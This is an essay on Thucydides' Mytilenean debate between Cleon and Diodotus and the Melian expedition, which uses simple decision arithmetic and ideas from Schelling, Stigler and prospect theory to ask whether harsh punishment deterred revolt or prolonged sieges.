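Historians have long suspected Thucydides of a grudge against Cleon. According to an ancient biography, Cleon was to blame for Thucydides' exile, and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Revisiting the Pylos Episode and Thucydides' 'Bias' Against Cleon*, thinks Thucydides probably did hold him responsible. The dispute is mostly about events in 425, when Cleon promised to capture or kill a force of Spartans trapped on the island of Sphacteria within twenty days. Some of the Athenians laughed. Cleon kept the promise, but Thucydides still called it mad. The nineteenth-century historian George Grote replied in his *History of Greece* that only the people who laughed were ridiculous. But Grote also thought Cleon had done real harm shortly before by wrecking peace talks with Sparta.

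Nikolaidis draws the opposite lesson from the same episode. Thucydides disliked Cleon but recorded his success at Sphacteria, even though it made Thucydides' own judgment look foolish, so he does not seem to have falsified events. This is a good argument for trusting the narrative but a weaker one for trusting the speech, because plenty of Athenians could have contradicted Thucydides about the prisoners from Sphacteria, while far fewer could have corrected his version of what Cleon said in 427.

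Foster doubts that Thucydides needed to blacken Cleon. Thucydides' readers had lived through the defeat of 404, when the Athenians remembered with fear what they had done to other cities, including Scione, whose men they had killed under a decree that Cleon proposed. Almost all the fourth-century writers who mention Cleon are also hostile, and Foster suggests that he may simply have been a bad leader. The classicist Neville Morley is less sure. In an essay that Safranski reposted in *Thucydides Roundtable, Addendum*, he cites a mid-fourth-century lawsuit in which a speaker told an Athenian jury that Cleon had won greater renown than anyone else in the city. Morley reasons that the speaker would not have said this if he expected it to offend the jurors. Nikolaidis thinks one such remark barely changes the picture, but it does suggest that ordinary Athenians may have remembered Cleon more kindly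 than the writers did.

In his speech on Mytilene, Cleon does not entirely fit the portrait of a flatterer. Thucydides complains that the politicians after Pericles let the people's pleasures guide their advice, yet here Cleon abuses his audience and, as the historian D. M. Lewis observed, argues against what was clearly the prevailing opinion. Andrews suggests that he was offering the citizens a different pleasure, that of satisfying their anger. That may explain much of the speech, but not the remarks on what makes allies revolt, which are a real argument about policy. Diodotus evidently thought this was the argument he had to defeat, because he told the assembly that the question was not one of justice.

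## Why did Diodotus want them spared, and does his argument hold?

Everything we know about Diodotus, son of Eucrates, comes from Thucydides' account of this debate. He had spoken strongly against the killing at the first assembly and lost, though Thucydides does not say how he argued. His answer to Cleon on the second day fills chapters 42 to 48 of the third book, and like Cleon he spends a good part of it discussing speech-making before he turns to Mytilene.

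He then makes four arguments. The death penalty will not prevent revolts, because people who revolt expect to win. It will make revolts longer and more expensive, because men who are going to die anyway have no reason to surrender. It will turn the people of the allied cities, who are now friendly to Athens, into enemies. And the Athenians would do better to watch their allies closely before a revolt than to punish them harshly after one. These arguments don't depend on each other, and some are much better than others.

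### Why he appeals only to interest

Diodotus tells the citizens that they are sitting in a political assembly, not a court. He says that whatever the Mytileneans deserve, he would recommend killing or pardoning them only if it benefited Athens. He ends by asking his listeners to give pity no more weight than Cleon wants them to.

This seems an odd way to address people who had come back because they felt remorse. De Ste. Croix (1954), in *The Character of the Athenian Empire*, finds it hard to believe that self-interest alone changed their minds, since Thucydides says that they thought the decree savage before the second debate began. But Diodotus needed to persuade some of the citizens who didn't feel that way, and Cleon had just told them that pity was fatal to an empire. A speaker who says he doesn't care what happens to the Mytileneans is harder to accuse of softness. De Ste. Croix quotes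 the classicist John Finley, who thought that a man arguing for simple decency had to talk in terms of calculation.

Diodotus comes close to admitting this himself. In chapter 43, before giving his own advice, he complains that the Athenians suspect good advice as much as bad, so that even the best adviser has to lie to be believed. He also complains that speakers are held responsible for their advice but voters are not, and says that people would judge more calmly if both suffered equally when a policy failed.

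If Diodotus is lying, it may be about his indifference to justice. Several commentators, including Orwin (1984) in *The Just and the advantageous in Thucydides*, have focused on the debate's vocabulary of justice, which ranges from fairness to lawsuits to revenge. *The dikê of Diodotus*, a conference paper on the same vocabulary, points out that Diodotus abandons his professed indifference in chapter 47, where he warns the Athenians that they will commit an injustice if they kill people who have helped them.

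Diodotus's remarks on human nature may also be a disguised plea for the Mytileneans. Cleon had said that only unwilling offenders deserve mercy, and had told the assembly not to excuse the revolt as a human error. Diodotus never asks for that excuse. He says that all men and cities are prone to err and that no law will stop them, which he presents as a point about deterrence. But a listener who accepted this would have found it harder to keep blaming the Mytileneans.

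Diodotus may also not have been fully honest about the people of Mytilene. He says they had nothing to do with the revolt, and a few sentences later he says that even if they were guilty, the Athenians should pretend not to know.

Sancho Rocher (2013), in *Tucídides, sobre la mentira*, finds a pattern in Thucydides' debates: frank speeches lead to results a city can more or less control, while deceitful ones lead citizens to confuse what they want with what is real. If Diodotus is deceiving the assembly, he does not fit this pattern well, because most readers think Thucydides agrees with him. The paradox about honest liars may be Thucydides' own, and we cannot know what Diodotus privately believed, but we can still ask whether he was right about how allies would behave.

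### Does hope defeat every threat?

Diodotus begins by saying that penalties were probably milder in early times, but people ignored them, so lawmakers made them harsher until most serious offences carried death. People ignore that too, so he argues that the Athenians must either find something more frightening or admit that the death penalty doesn't deter. Poverty makes people desperate and wealth makes them greedy. They hope that success will be easy, and luck sometimes rewards those who were badly prepared, which tempts others to try. Cities are even more reckless than individuals, because freedom or empire is at stake and because each man in a crowd overrates his own strength. No city, he says, ever revolted without believing that it and its allies were strong enough to succeed.

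Taken strictly, this would make all punishment useless, including the "moderate chastisements" that Diodotus himself later recommends. His evidence is also selective. He considers only the people who committed crimes despite the death penalty. He cannot count those it deterred, or the cities that considered leaving the alliance and decided not to risk it. Luginbill points out that fear does restrain people elsewhere in Thucydides. After a run of defeats, the Spartans became so timid that they expected every move to fail.

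A more modest version of the argument is much stronger. The effect of a penalty depends on how likely people think they are to suffer it. A city that puts its chance of defeat at one in ten will discount even a massacre by nine-tenths, so Athens gains little by threatening a harsher penalty. The Mytileneans partly fit this, since they were counting on Spartan help and thought Athens was exhausted. But their envoys admitted that they had revolted too early and without preparation, and gave fear of Athens as their reason. Diodotus says much about hope and greed as causes of revolt, but very little about fear of the ruling city.

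Luginbill also finds an inconsistency here, and refers to earlier discussions by Debnar and Manuwald. In chapter 45 Diodotus says that examples cannot restrain people, but in chapter 46 he expects the next rebels to learn from the example of Mytilene and refuse to surrender. Luginbill explains that Diodotus treats human nature as uncontrollable when desire drives it, but not when fear does. He adds that Diodotus wins the vote by making angry men worry about the consequences, which restrains them in a way he has just called impossible.

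The inconsistency is less serious than it looks, because the two chapters are about different moments. People planning a revolt still have their ships, their grain and their allies' promises. After months of siege, they can judge their chances better. At Mytilene, even Salaethus had stopped expecting the Spartan fleet by the end. People who know they are losing may pay close attention to a threat they ignored when they expected to win.

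### What a longer siege would cost

Diodotus claims that under the existing policy, a rebel city that sees it cannot win will come to terms while it can still repay the cost of the war and go on paying tribute. If Athens makes death the penalty for revolt, he argues, every city will prepare more thoroughly and hold out to the end, since surrendering early will gain it nothing. Athens will then pay for a longer siege and recover a ruined city that yields no revenue. Cleon had used the same prospect of a ruined city to argue for the killing.

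This argument works as long as the besieged compare what will happen to them if they surrender with what will happen if they don't, so it does not depend on any theory of human nature. The decree would have made the two outcomes the same, which would have removed their incentive to surrender.

The end of the siege of Mytilene supports Diodotus. When the people forced the surrender, they left their fate to the Athenians, which was reasonable only if they thought most of them would probably live. They had weapons and a Spartan officer to lead them, and if they had known that Athens would kill every man, they would have had nothing to lose by fighting.

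We can make a rough estimate of what further resistance would have cost, using the size of the force on Lesbos, the usual pay for a trireme's crew and the infantry pay at Potidaea:

40 ships × 1 talent = 40 talents a month

1,000 men × 2 drachmae × 30 days = 60,000 drachmae = 10 talents a month

If the whole force had stayed in place, each extra month would have cost about 50 talents, a quarter of what the Athenians had just raised by taxing their own property.

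Diodotus is less convincing when he claims that rebels were already surrendering promptly under the existing policy, because the two most recent sieges do not show this. Potidaea had held out until there were reports of cannibalism, and Mytilene until its food was gone. By then, neither city could have repaid much.

His reasoning also counts against treating every rebel city gently. If a city that surrenders when its grain runs out gets the same terms as one that surrenders in the first week, it again has no reason to hurry. The argument supports a penalty that grows the longer a city holds out, and Mytilene would have done rather badly under it, since it had resisted for about a year. Diodotus never says how severe his moderate punishments should be, or whether they should depend on when a city surrenders. He could reply that the common people surrendered as soon as they had the weapons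 to do it, so the delay was not their fault. That reply depends on his third argument, that Athens should treat the people and the few differently.

### Were the people on Athens' side?

Diodotus says that the people in every city are friendly to Athens. They either refuse to join the few in a revolt or, if forced to take part, oppose the rebels from the start, so Athens has most of the inhabitants on its side when it fights a rebel city. If Athens kills the people of Mytilene, who handed over the town, the few in the next city can tell their people that Athens punishes the innocent and the guilty alike, and the whole population will then support the revolt.

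Whether ordinary people in the subject cities favoured Athens is one of the longest-running disputes about the empire, and de Ste. Croix's article started the modern phase of it. Thucydides says more than once that the subjects hated Athens and longed to be free. De Ste. Croix thought that Thucydides sincerely believed this and that his own narrative proves him wrong. In nearly every city where Thucydides gives any detail about internal politics, only the few are hostile to Athens.

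Several of his examples come from Brasidas' campaign in the north. The common people of Acanthus wanted to stay with Athens, and the city gave in partly because Brasidas was threatening its vineyards just before the grape harvest. At Torone a small group let him in, and some of the other citizens took refuge in a fort with the Athenian garrison. Sane and Dium were tiny towns surrounded by cities that had joined Brasidas, but they refused to surrender even while he ravaged their land.

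De Ste. Croix found much the same thing in the years after 413, when the Athenians had lost a huge expedition in Sicily and were at their weakest. The few at Chios planned a revolt but did not dare tell the people until a Spartan force had arrived. The people of Samos stayed loyal to the end of the war. The Peloponnesians sacked Iasus, on the coast of Asia Minor, in 412, but it was back on the Athenian side seven years later, when the Spartan commander Lysander captured it and killed its eight hundred men. In Sicily, when part of the Athenian army was about to surrender, the Syracusans offered freedom to any islanders serving with it who would change sides. Thucydides says that the men of only a few cities accepted.

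De Ste. Croix found signs of a party that favoured Athens in every city he examined except Ephesus and perhaps Miletus. He assumed that most of the cities we know nothing about were like the ones we know about. He also counted Diodotus' statement as evidence, so using his article to prove Diodotus right is partly circular, but most of his examples have nothing to do with the debate.

Low (2008) explains in *The Athenian Empire* that, according to the theory, the poor cared more about having a democracy inside their city than about the city's independence, and Athens protected democracies. De Ste. Croix did limit the theory, saying in a passage quoted in *Athens and Its Allies* (2023) that he sees no reason why the lower classes should have wanted to remain in the empire if their city could be reasonably sure of staying independent outside it. Few cities could be sure of that during a war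 with Sparta, which preferred oligarchies in power.

Low describes several criticisms of de Ste. Croix. Bradeen and others thought that he gave Thucydides too little credit for impartiality, and that the Mytileneans' complaints about Athens in one of Thucydides' speeches reflect what Mytileneans thought. Other critics think de Ste. Croix trusted Thucydides too much, because a historian chooses even small details to suit his story. Ostwald questioned how committed the Athenians were to setting up democracies. Ruschenbusch argued that civil wars in Greek cities came less from conflict between rich and poor than from rivalry within the elite. If Ruschenbusch was right, Diodotus' argument is much weaker, because the people in a city may have been following one group of powerful men or another, and Athens would have had no friendly class to lose.

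Jacqueline de Romilly made the most damaging reply, in an essay that Low reprints. She argued that we cannot infer what people thought from what they did, because hardly any small city was free to act on its opinions. At Megara, which was outside the empire, both parties waited to see whether the Athenians or Brasidas would win, and then the city opened its gates to Brasidas. At Stratos, an allied town in western Greece, the Athenians expelled the men they considered unreliable, so the town would naturally have looked loyal afterwards. The Samian democrats had killed two hundred of their opponents and exiled four hundred, and the Athenian fleet then used the island as its base. De Romilly also pointed out that the revolts came whenever Athens looked weak: after the plague, after Athenian failures at Megara and in Boeotia, and after the disaster in Sicily.

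De Romilly accepts that Athens had sincere supporters in the cities, but argues that we cannot tell from their actions how many there were. But by the same reasoning, a city's changing sides with a Spartan fleet offshore doesn't prove that its citizens hated Athens. She relies instead on Thucydides' general statements about public opinion, the very statements de Ste. Croix had questioned.

Canevaro and Lewis (2024) argue that new research contradicts some of de Ste. Croix's basic convictions but strengthens his overall case. Historians have returned to the division between the masses and the elite, and some now see Greek oligarchy as essentially a reaction against the people. They have also moved several supposedly imperial decrees to later dates and paid more attention to the empire's economic benefits. Canevaro and Lewis add that this prosperity enlarged the slave markets, at the expense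 of the regions that supplied the slaves. So the empire did not benefit all of the poor, even if it benefited poor citizens of the allied cities.

Diodotus' argument works on either view. If de Ste. Croix is right, the decree would have thrown away real loyalty. If de Romilly is right, most people went along with whichever side seemed safer, so they would come over to the Athenians once Athens was winning, provided they expected to be spared. A massacre at Mytilene would have made them doubt that. Diodotus probably exaggerates when he calls the people friends of Athens, but he only needs them to be less committed to the revolt than the few were. That was true at Mytilene, where the people were the first to give up. Another test of the idea came four years later, when Mende, a city in the north, revolted.

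### Watching the allies instead

Diodotus' last argument is that the Athenians are severe at the wrong time. They hold a free people down by force, and when it rebels, as is natural, they think they have to punish it harshly. He wants them to watch free people so carefully beforehand that they never think of revolting, and if a revolt happens anyway, to blame as few people as possible.

This was sensible, but the revolt of Mytilene shows why it was difficult. The Athenians had received several warnings and had not wanted to believe them. They had few people stationed elsewhere. De Ste. Croix notes that when Brasidas reached the north in 424, Thucydides mentions only one Athenian garrison there, at Amphipolis. The Athenians sent more garrisons that winter, after the revolts had begun.

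The Athenians did something closer to what Diodotus recommended at Chios in 425, two years after his speech. They suspected the Chians of planning a revolt and made them pull down a new wall. Chios did not revolt until 412, though we cannot tell how much the wall's removal contributed to the delay. De Romilly observes that the Athenians and the Chians were equally afraid of what the other might do. The Mytileneans had revolted largely because they expected to lose their independence, and an ally might easily have come to expect the same if Athens inspected its walls and questioned its citizens. Close supervision could also be harsh in itself, as the men expelled from Stratos had found.

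It was too late to watch Mytilene more carefully, because its people had already rebelled. The assembly had to decide what to do with them, and Diodotus' only advice on that in his last argument was to blame as few of them as possible.

### The men he left to be judged

Diodotus asked the Athenians to judge the men Paches had sent to Athens before punishing them, but he did not ask for these men to be spared. *The dikê of Diodotus* criticizes this request because, after telling the citizens that they are not a court, he returns to courtroom language and offers them revenge on men whose guilt rests on one general's opinion. The paper also finds something sinister in his suggestion that they do this "at leisure".

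Cleon, not Diodotus, proposed the executions, and the vote on Diodotus' own proposal was so close that he might have lost it if he had asked for more leniency. But a thousand deaths, if that figure is right, are hard to reconcile with his advice to blame as few people as possible, and Thucydides does not record him objecting to Cleon's motion.

The executions also weakened the incentive to surrender. The leaders of the next rebel city would know that Athens had spared most of the people of Mytilene and killed the men it held responsible. The people would have a reason to surrender, but their rulers, who usually had the weapons, would have a reason to hold out. Another oligarchy could avoid Salaethus' mistake by refusing to arm the people, and the siege would then last as long as the rulers could keep control of the city.

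## When does certain death make a losing side fight on?

When Cleon and Diodotus argue about whether harsh punishment works, they have different cities in mind for much of the debate. Cleon is thinking of an ally at peace that is considering revolt. When Diodotus talks about sieges, he is thinking of a city that has already revolted and is running out of food. Both men could be right, because the threat of death could frighten the ally into staying loyal and also make the besieged city hold out longer. The question is then which effect is larger, and simple arithmetic can help answer it.

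### Two decisions

Suppose the citizens of an allied city could give each possible outcome a score. These scores are invented:

- winning their freedom: 100
- staying loyal to Athens: 70
- surrendering on terms after a failed revolt: 50
- death: 0

If they stay loyal, they get 70 for certain. To find what a revolt is worth, they multiply the score of each outcome by how likely they think it is, and add the results. Call their believed chance of success *p*. Revolt looks better than loyalty in these cases:

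If failure means death: 100*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) > 70, so *p* > 0.7

If failure means terms: 100*p* + 50 × (1 − *p*) > 70, so *p* > 0.4

The threat of death changes the decision only for cities that put their chance of a successful revolt between 0.4 and 0.7. Cities above that range will revolt whatever the penalty, and cities below it will stay loyal. Cleon's argument for deterrence applies to the cities within the range, and Diodotus's claims about human nature do not show that no such cities exist.

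The number of cities between the two thresholds depends on how much the allies value staying loyal. If loyalty is worth 90 to them, they will revolt only when their chance of success is above 0.9 if they expect death for failing, or 0.8 if they expect terms, so the threat of death hardly matters. If loyalty is worth 55, the thresholds are 0.55 and 0.1. So Cleon's policy is most useful to an empire whose allies dislike it. The Athenians could also have discouraged revolt by treating the allies better. An ally that values loyalty at 85 and expects terms has a threshold of 0.7, the same as an ally that values loyalty at 70 and expects death. The Mytileneans said they expected to lose their independence even if they stayed loyal. If that made loyalty worth no more to them than surrender on terms, any chance of success would have justified a revolt, unless they expected something worse than terms.

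Now suppose that the revolt has gone badly. The fleet the citizens were hoping for has not come, and they put their chance of rescue at 0.05. They can no longer choose loyalty. They can surrender or fight on, and if the Athenians will kill them in either case, the comparison is:

Surrender: 0

Fight on: 0.05 × 100 = 5

Fighting on is worth only 5 to them, but surrendering is worth nothing, so they fight on. They don't need to be brave, hate Athens or deceive themselves about their chances. If they would instead get terms by surrendering now and be killed only if the Athenians captured the city later, surrendering would be worth 50 and fighting on still 5, so they would surrender.

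### What the difference costs the besieger

Potidaea gives an idea of how much it can cost to besiege a city that holds out to the end. Thucydides puts the cost of the whole siege at 2,000 talents. The infantry cost a talent a day for a little more than two years, or about 800 talents of that total.

Imagine ten allies whose believed chances of success run from 0.05 to 0.95 in equal steps. If failure means death, three of them revolt. If failure means terms, six do. Suppose also that a siege costs Athens 500 talents when the city surrenders early and 2,000 when it fights to the end:

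Death for every rebel: 3 revolts × 2,000 talents = 6,000 talents

Terms for rebels who surrender early, death for the rest: 6 revolts × 500 talents = 3,000 talents

Cleon's policy costs twice as much even though it prevents half the revolts. This result depends on the difference in cost between the two kinds of siege. If a fight to the end cost only 800 talents, his policy would be cheaper, at a total of 2,400. It would also look better if the Athenians counted the revolts that might succeed or spread, since the calculation above assumes that Athens wins every siege. But the calculation also leaves out the revenue that Athens loses when it kills the people who work the land, which would make his policy look worse.

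### Why mercy for everyone also fails

Suppose instead that the Athenians grant terms worth 50 to every rebel city, however long it resists. The besieged citizens, with their chance of 0.05, would then reason like this:

Surrender now: 50

Fight on: 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 50 = 52.5

The besieged lose nothing by waiting, and a fleet might still arrive. The margin is only 2.5, and the calculation leaves out hunger, so a few weeks of short rations could outweigh it. But hunger comes late in a siege, after the besieger has spent most of the money.

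To get an earlier surrender, the besieger has to make the terms worse with delay. Call the value of late capture *L*. The citizens give up when:

5 + 0.95*L* < 50, so *L* < about 47

A small reduction in the value of late capture is enough to make a city with almost no hope surrender. If the besieger wants the city to surrender sooner, while it still puts its chance at 0.3, late capture has to be worth less than about 29 to it. Diodotus mentioned one way to do this when he spoke of cities that come to terms while they can still refund the cost of the war. If Athens charged a rebel city for the war, the penalty would grow by a talent or more every day without anyone having to die.

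The Athenians had recently spared the people of Potidaea, who surrendered in the winter of 430/29 after enduring the worst of a famine. According to Thucydides, the terms allowed them and their families to leave with one garment for each man, two for each woman, and a fixed sum of money for the journey. They lost their city, which Athens later resettled. A Mytilenean weighing a revolt eighteen months later could have concluded that a city could resist until its food ran out and its people could still leave alive.

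### Penalties that grow with the offence

Writers on criminal law found the same problem. In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), Beccaria argued that more serious crimes should carry heavier penalties. If two crimes of different gravity carry the same punishment, he wrote, "there is nothing to deter men from committing the greater" whenever it benefits them more.

The economist George Stigler turned this into a theory of enforcement in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970 (reprinted as Stigler, 1974). He asks why the state doesn't make every penalty enormous. A criminal who faces a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine expects to pay $100, and the state can raise that figure at almost no cost by raising the fine. Stigler answers that criminals also choose how much crime to commit. A thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take five thousand. If the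 law executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, a man who has already committed the assault risks nothing more by killing his victim. Stigler adds that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because someone who may be punished anyway has less to lose by offending. Diodotus made much the same point about killing a city's common people along with its oligarchs.

In a siege, the greater offence is another month of resistance, so the besieger needs a penalty that increases with delay. Because no penalty is worse than death, he can punish delay more severely only by giving those who surrender early a penalty lighter than death. That also lightens the penalty for revolting, and a few more cities will take the risk. In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) similarly found that, for ordinary crime, the expected penalty for less harmful acts should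 rise by less than the harm does, and that the law should leave some very minor acts unpunished.

The besieger can keep this loss small, because early surrender doesn't have to be worth as much as 50. The arithmetic for four policies is as follows:

| What Athens does to rebels | Cities revolt if they put their chance above | With a chance of 0.05, a besieged city |
|---|---|---|
| Kills them whenever they surrender | 0.7 | fights on (5 against 0) |
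| Grants terms worth 50, early or late | 0.4 | fights on (52.5 against 50) |
| Grants terms worth 50 early, kills them after late capture | 0.4 | surrenders (50 against 5) |
| Grants terms worth 20 early, kills them after late capture | 0.625 | surrenders (20 against 5) |

Harsh terms that let people live deter almost as many revolts as certain death. Terms worth only 6 would raise the threshold for revolt to 0.68, and a city with a 0.05 chance of winning would still accept them. But a city holds out longer before accepting harsher terms. When late capture means death, it accepts terms worth 50 once its chance drops below 0.5, terms worth 20 only below 0.2, and terms worth 6 only below 0.06. Harsher terms therefore prevent some revolts and prolong others, and the best choice depends on how expensive sieges are.

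The Athenians finally spared most of Mytilene's citizens, whose case is close to the last row of the table, and executed others, whose case is close to the first. In the next city to rebel, ordinary citizens might therefore compare 20 with 5, while their leaders compared 0 with 5.

### Threats before the revolt, terms afterwards

The arithmetic also shows why the Athenians would have trouble sticking to any of these policies. They gain by threatening death before a revolt, because the threat keeps more cities loyal, but once a siege has begun they gain by offering terms. The allies can work this out too, and one that expects Athens to offer terms worth 50 in the end will revolt at any chance of success above 0.4, whatever the Athenians have threatened.

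This is the commitment problem, which the American economist Thomas Schelling made central to the study of conflict in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). Hervey (2018), in *Rationality, Realism, and the Melian Dialogue*, notes that Schelling refers to the Melian talks in the later book. Schelling also saw that a threat depends on a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. If a man with a gun tells an intruder to stop or be shot, the intruder has a reason to stop only if he believes he won't be shot once he does.

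Cleon wanted to make the threat of death believable by carrying it out, but the Athenians could not easily become known for ruthlessness towards men who had surrendered and still expect besieged cities to trust them.

However, a desperate city may accept a promise that it mostly disbelieves. If the citizens think there is a probability *t* that the victor will keep a promise of terms worth 50, and that he will otherwise kill them, surrender is worth 50*t*. With a 0.05 chance of rescue, fighting on is worth 5, so they surrender when *t* is above 0.1.

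The Plataeans did something like this in the summer that Mytilene fell. The Spartan commander could have stormed the town, but according to Thucydides he had orders not to. Sparta wanted to be able to claim that Plataea had come over willingly, in case a peace treaty made each side return the places it had captured. So he sent a herald to offer the defenders Spartan judges, who would punish the guilty but nobody "without form of law". The Plataeans were starving and accepted at once. Five judges arrived, brought no charge, and asked the prisoners whether they had done the Spartans and their allies any service in the war. The Plataeans said they feared they had been deceived, since a true answer would condemn them. The Spartans executed them. The Plataeans' only leverage had been Sparta's need for a voluntary surrender, and they lost it when they surrendered.

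Victors can make a promise easier to believe by fulfilling it immediately, as the Athenian generals did at Potidaea by letting the defenders leave. Athenians at home were angry that the generals had granted terms without instructions, because they thought the city would soon have had to surrender unconditionally. They may have been right, but every day of waiting would have cost at least another talent, and the generals could see their troops suffering in an exposed position. The anger at home also gave the next besieged city reason to wonder whether a general's word would bind the assembly.

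People can also trust a promise when the victor will profit from keeping it. The Lesbians paid the Athenian landowners 90 talents a year in rent, which gave the landowners good reason to want them alive. A victor who gets nothing from the survivors has only his reputation, and perhaps his conscience, as a reason to keep his word.

Dal Borgo, whose doctoral thesis treats Thucydides as an early game theorist, defended the comparison in *The Melian Dilemma* (2019). Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. *Project Fear* (Serafim, 2026) reports the values that Dal Borgo gives to the two sides at Melos. If the Melians submit, both sides gain. If Athens destroys them, they lose everything and Athens is no worse off than before. On those values, Athens could have destroyed the Melians without loss and had a reason to keep its promise to spare them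 if they submitted, so they had grounds for believing both the threat and the promise. The offer alone cannot explain why they still refused, and the usual explanation is that they overrated their chances.

### Cities that expect to win

So far, the citizens have had a sensible idea of their chances. Diodotus thought that rebels never do. Suppose he was right, and every city that thinks of revolting puts its chance at 0.8:

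If failure means death: 0.8 × 100 = 80

If failure means terms: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90

Both figures are above 70, so these cities revolt under either policy. In this case, the threat of death prevents no revolts but still prolongs the sieges.

Diodotus could not have learned from rebels alone that the death penalty fails to deter revolt. If the penalty deters as Cleon hopes, only cities that put their chance of success above some threshold, such as 0.7, will revolt. The Mytileneans' confidence is therefore equally good evidence for Cleon.

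There are better reasons to think that cities overrate their chances. Hesk, in *Greek Thinking, Fast and Slow*, compares Greek texts about public decisions with modern psychology. Psychologists have found that people tend to underestimate the cost and length of projects, and to give skill too much credit and luck too little. They have also found that close-knit groups can come to feel invulnerable and so take risks. Diodotus made a similar point when he said that each man in a crowd exaggerates his own strength. Hesk also discusses Euripides' *Suppliant Women*, which Athenians watched in the 420s. The king of Argos admits in it that he attacked Thebes against his seer's advice because the shouting of the young men had overwhelmed his judgment.

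The Athenians judged risk no better than their allies did. In 415 the general Nicias tried to talk the assembly out of invading Sicily by describing the huge force it would need, but the citizens voted to send it. The Strategy Bridge's *Prospect Theory and the Problem of Strategy* (2017) argues that they thought staking more on the gamble made it safer, an interpretation it credits to the historian Josiah Ober.

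Ober and Tomer Perry set out the general argument in *Thucydides as a Prospect Theorist* (2014). Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, describes how people choose between risks. People tend to judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and they become more willing to gamble when every safe option looks like a loss. In Serafim's summary, Ober and Perry connect hope with overestimating one's advantages, as Diodotus does, and observe that people take risks when they expect to win and avoid them when they expect to lose. Serafim puts more weight on losses. He argues that the Melians saw submission as the certain loss of their independence and preferred a slim chance of Spartan help, so Athenian threats pushed them towards defiance.

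These two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they apply to different offers, because people who expect to lose cannot be both more cautious and more reckless in response to the same one. A beaten city may be cautious if surrender looks bearable but reckless if it looks like ruin.

Some arithmetic shows how far the fear of loss could change the result. Suppose the besieged citizens measure everything from the freedom they set out to win. Surrender on terms is then a loss of 50, and death a loss of 100. Suppose too that a loss twice as large feels less than twice as bad, and that the pain grows with the square root of the loss, to 7.1 for surrender and 10 for death. The citizens now fight on whenever:

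(1 − *p*) × 10 < 7.1, so *p* > about 0.29

Without this effect, they would fight on only if their chance were above 0.5. People who feel this way will therefore resist for longer, but at a chance of 0.05 they still surrender, unless they badly exaggerate that chance. Prospect theory isn't needed to explain why men fight on when they will die in any case, because comparing 5 with 0 is enough.

The defenders' overconfidence harms the besieger more if it lasts into the siege. Citizens who still put their chance of rescue at 0.6 will refuse terms worth 50, even when late capture means death, because holding out is worth 60 to them. No schedule of penalties will make them surrender until they lower their estimate of that chance. As long as the rulers of Mytilene believed Salaethus about the Spartan fleet, they had a reason to refuse any terms the Athenians were likely to offer.

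## Why did Athens kill the men of Melos?

The rulers of Melos also counted on help from Sparta. In the summer of 416 BC they told the envoys of an Athenian army that the Spartans would come, and they refused to submit. No Spartans came, and the city surrendered the following winter. The Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children as slaves and later settled the island themselves.

### Earlier attempts on the island

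Melos covers only about fifty-nine square miles. Bosworth (2009), in *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue*, estimates its population at perhaps 3,000, but warns that the calculation, based on the number of settlers Athens later sent, is highly speculative. The Melians contributed two fifty-oared ships when the Greeks fought the Persian fleet in 480.

The Athenians first tried to subdue Melos in 426, when Nicias landed with sixty ships and two thousand heavy infantry. Thucydides says they did so because the Melians were islanders and yet refused to be subjects, or even to join the alliance. Nicias ravaged the land, but the Melians did not give in, and the fleet left to attack Tanagra on the mainland.

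The assessors of 425/4 then put Melos down for 15 talents. Naxos and Andros, which they assessed at the same figure, had each paid less than seven in the 430s. If the population estimate is right, the demand was very heavy:

15 talents × 6,000 drachmae ÷ 3,000 people = 30 drachmae each

On Bosworth's estimate of the population, the assessment came to a month of a rower's pay from every man, woman and child on Melos. Either more people lived there than he thinks, or the assessors were not trying to set a realistic sum. The decree, as Attic Inscriptions Online translates it, ordered two copies on stone, one for the Council chamber and one for the Acropolis, so the Athenians had publicly claimed money from an island they had failed to conquer.

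Historians disagree about whether Melos was neutral before Athens attacked it. A stone found near Sparta lists contributions to a Spartan war fund, including twenty minae of silver from the Melians. By the heavier standard the Spartans used, this was about half an Athenian talent, enough to pay a trireme's crew for two weeks. Scholars have dated the stone anywhere from the 470s to the 380s. De Ste. Croix put the Melian gift in 427, which would make Nicias' raid look like a reprisal. William Loomis, who re-edited the text, also preferred a date early in the war, but thought the Melians might have paid because of the raid. In his encyclopedia article *Athens and Melos*, Bosworth says the stone is probably much later. An editor's postscript to Bosworth's earlier article reports that Michael Seaman reviewed the inscriptions cited as evidence against Melian neutrality and concluded that Thucydides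 had given the true reason for the expedition.

According to Thucydides, the Melians were no longer neutral by 416. They had turned openly hostile after the Athenians ravaged their land, though he mentions no hostile act by them. Athens and Sparta had also been at peace for five years, so Melian sympathy for Sparta was less of a threat than it had been in 426.

The Athenians now came with thirty ships of their own, six from Chios and two from Lesbos. In Richard Crawley's translation of Thucydides, the soldiers add up as follows:

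1,600 Athenian heavy infantry + 300 archers + 20 mounted archers + 1,500 allied heavy infantry = 3,420

The 1919 translation gives 1,200 Athenian heavy infantry, for a total of 3,020. Either way, the soldiers alone may have outnumbered the island's whole population. Nearly half came from the allies, many from other islands, so the force included some of the people Athens wanted to impress.

### Justice between unequals

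The generals, Cleomedes and Tisias, camped on Melian land and sent envoys before doing any damage. The Melians let the envoys speak only to the magistrates and the ruling few. The envoys said they understood this was because an uninterrupted speech might appeal to ordinary citizens. They suggested that the Melians also avoid a set speech and instead object to each point as it came up.

The Melians replied that the procedure was fair, but objected that the Athenians had brought an army and come as judges in their own case. They expected war if they won the argument and refused to submit, and slavery if they lost it. The Athenian envoys threatened to leave unless the Melians kept to the question of how to save their city.

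They also declined to offer the usual excuses, that defeating Persia had given Athens a right to its empire or that Melos had wronged them. In return, they did not want the Melians to argue that they had done no wrong. In Crawley's translation, they said that justice is at issue only between equally powerful sides, and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

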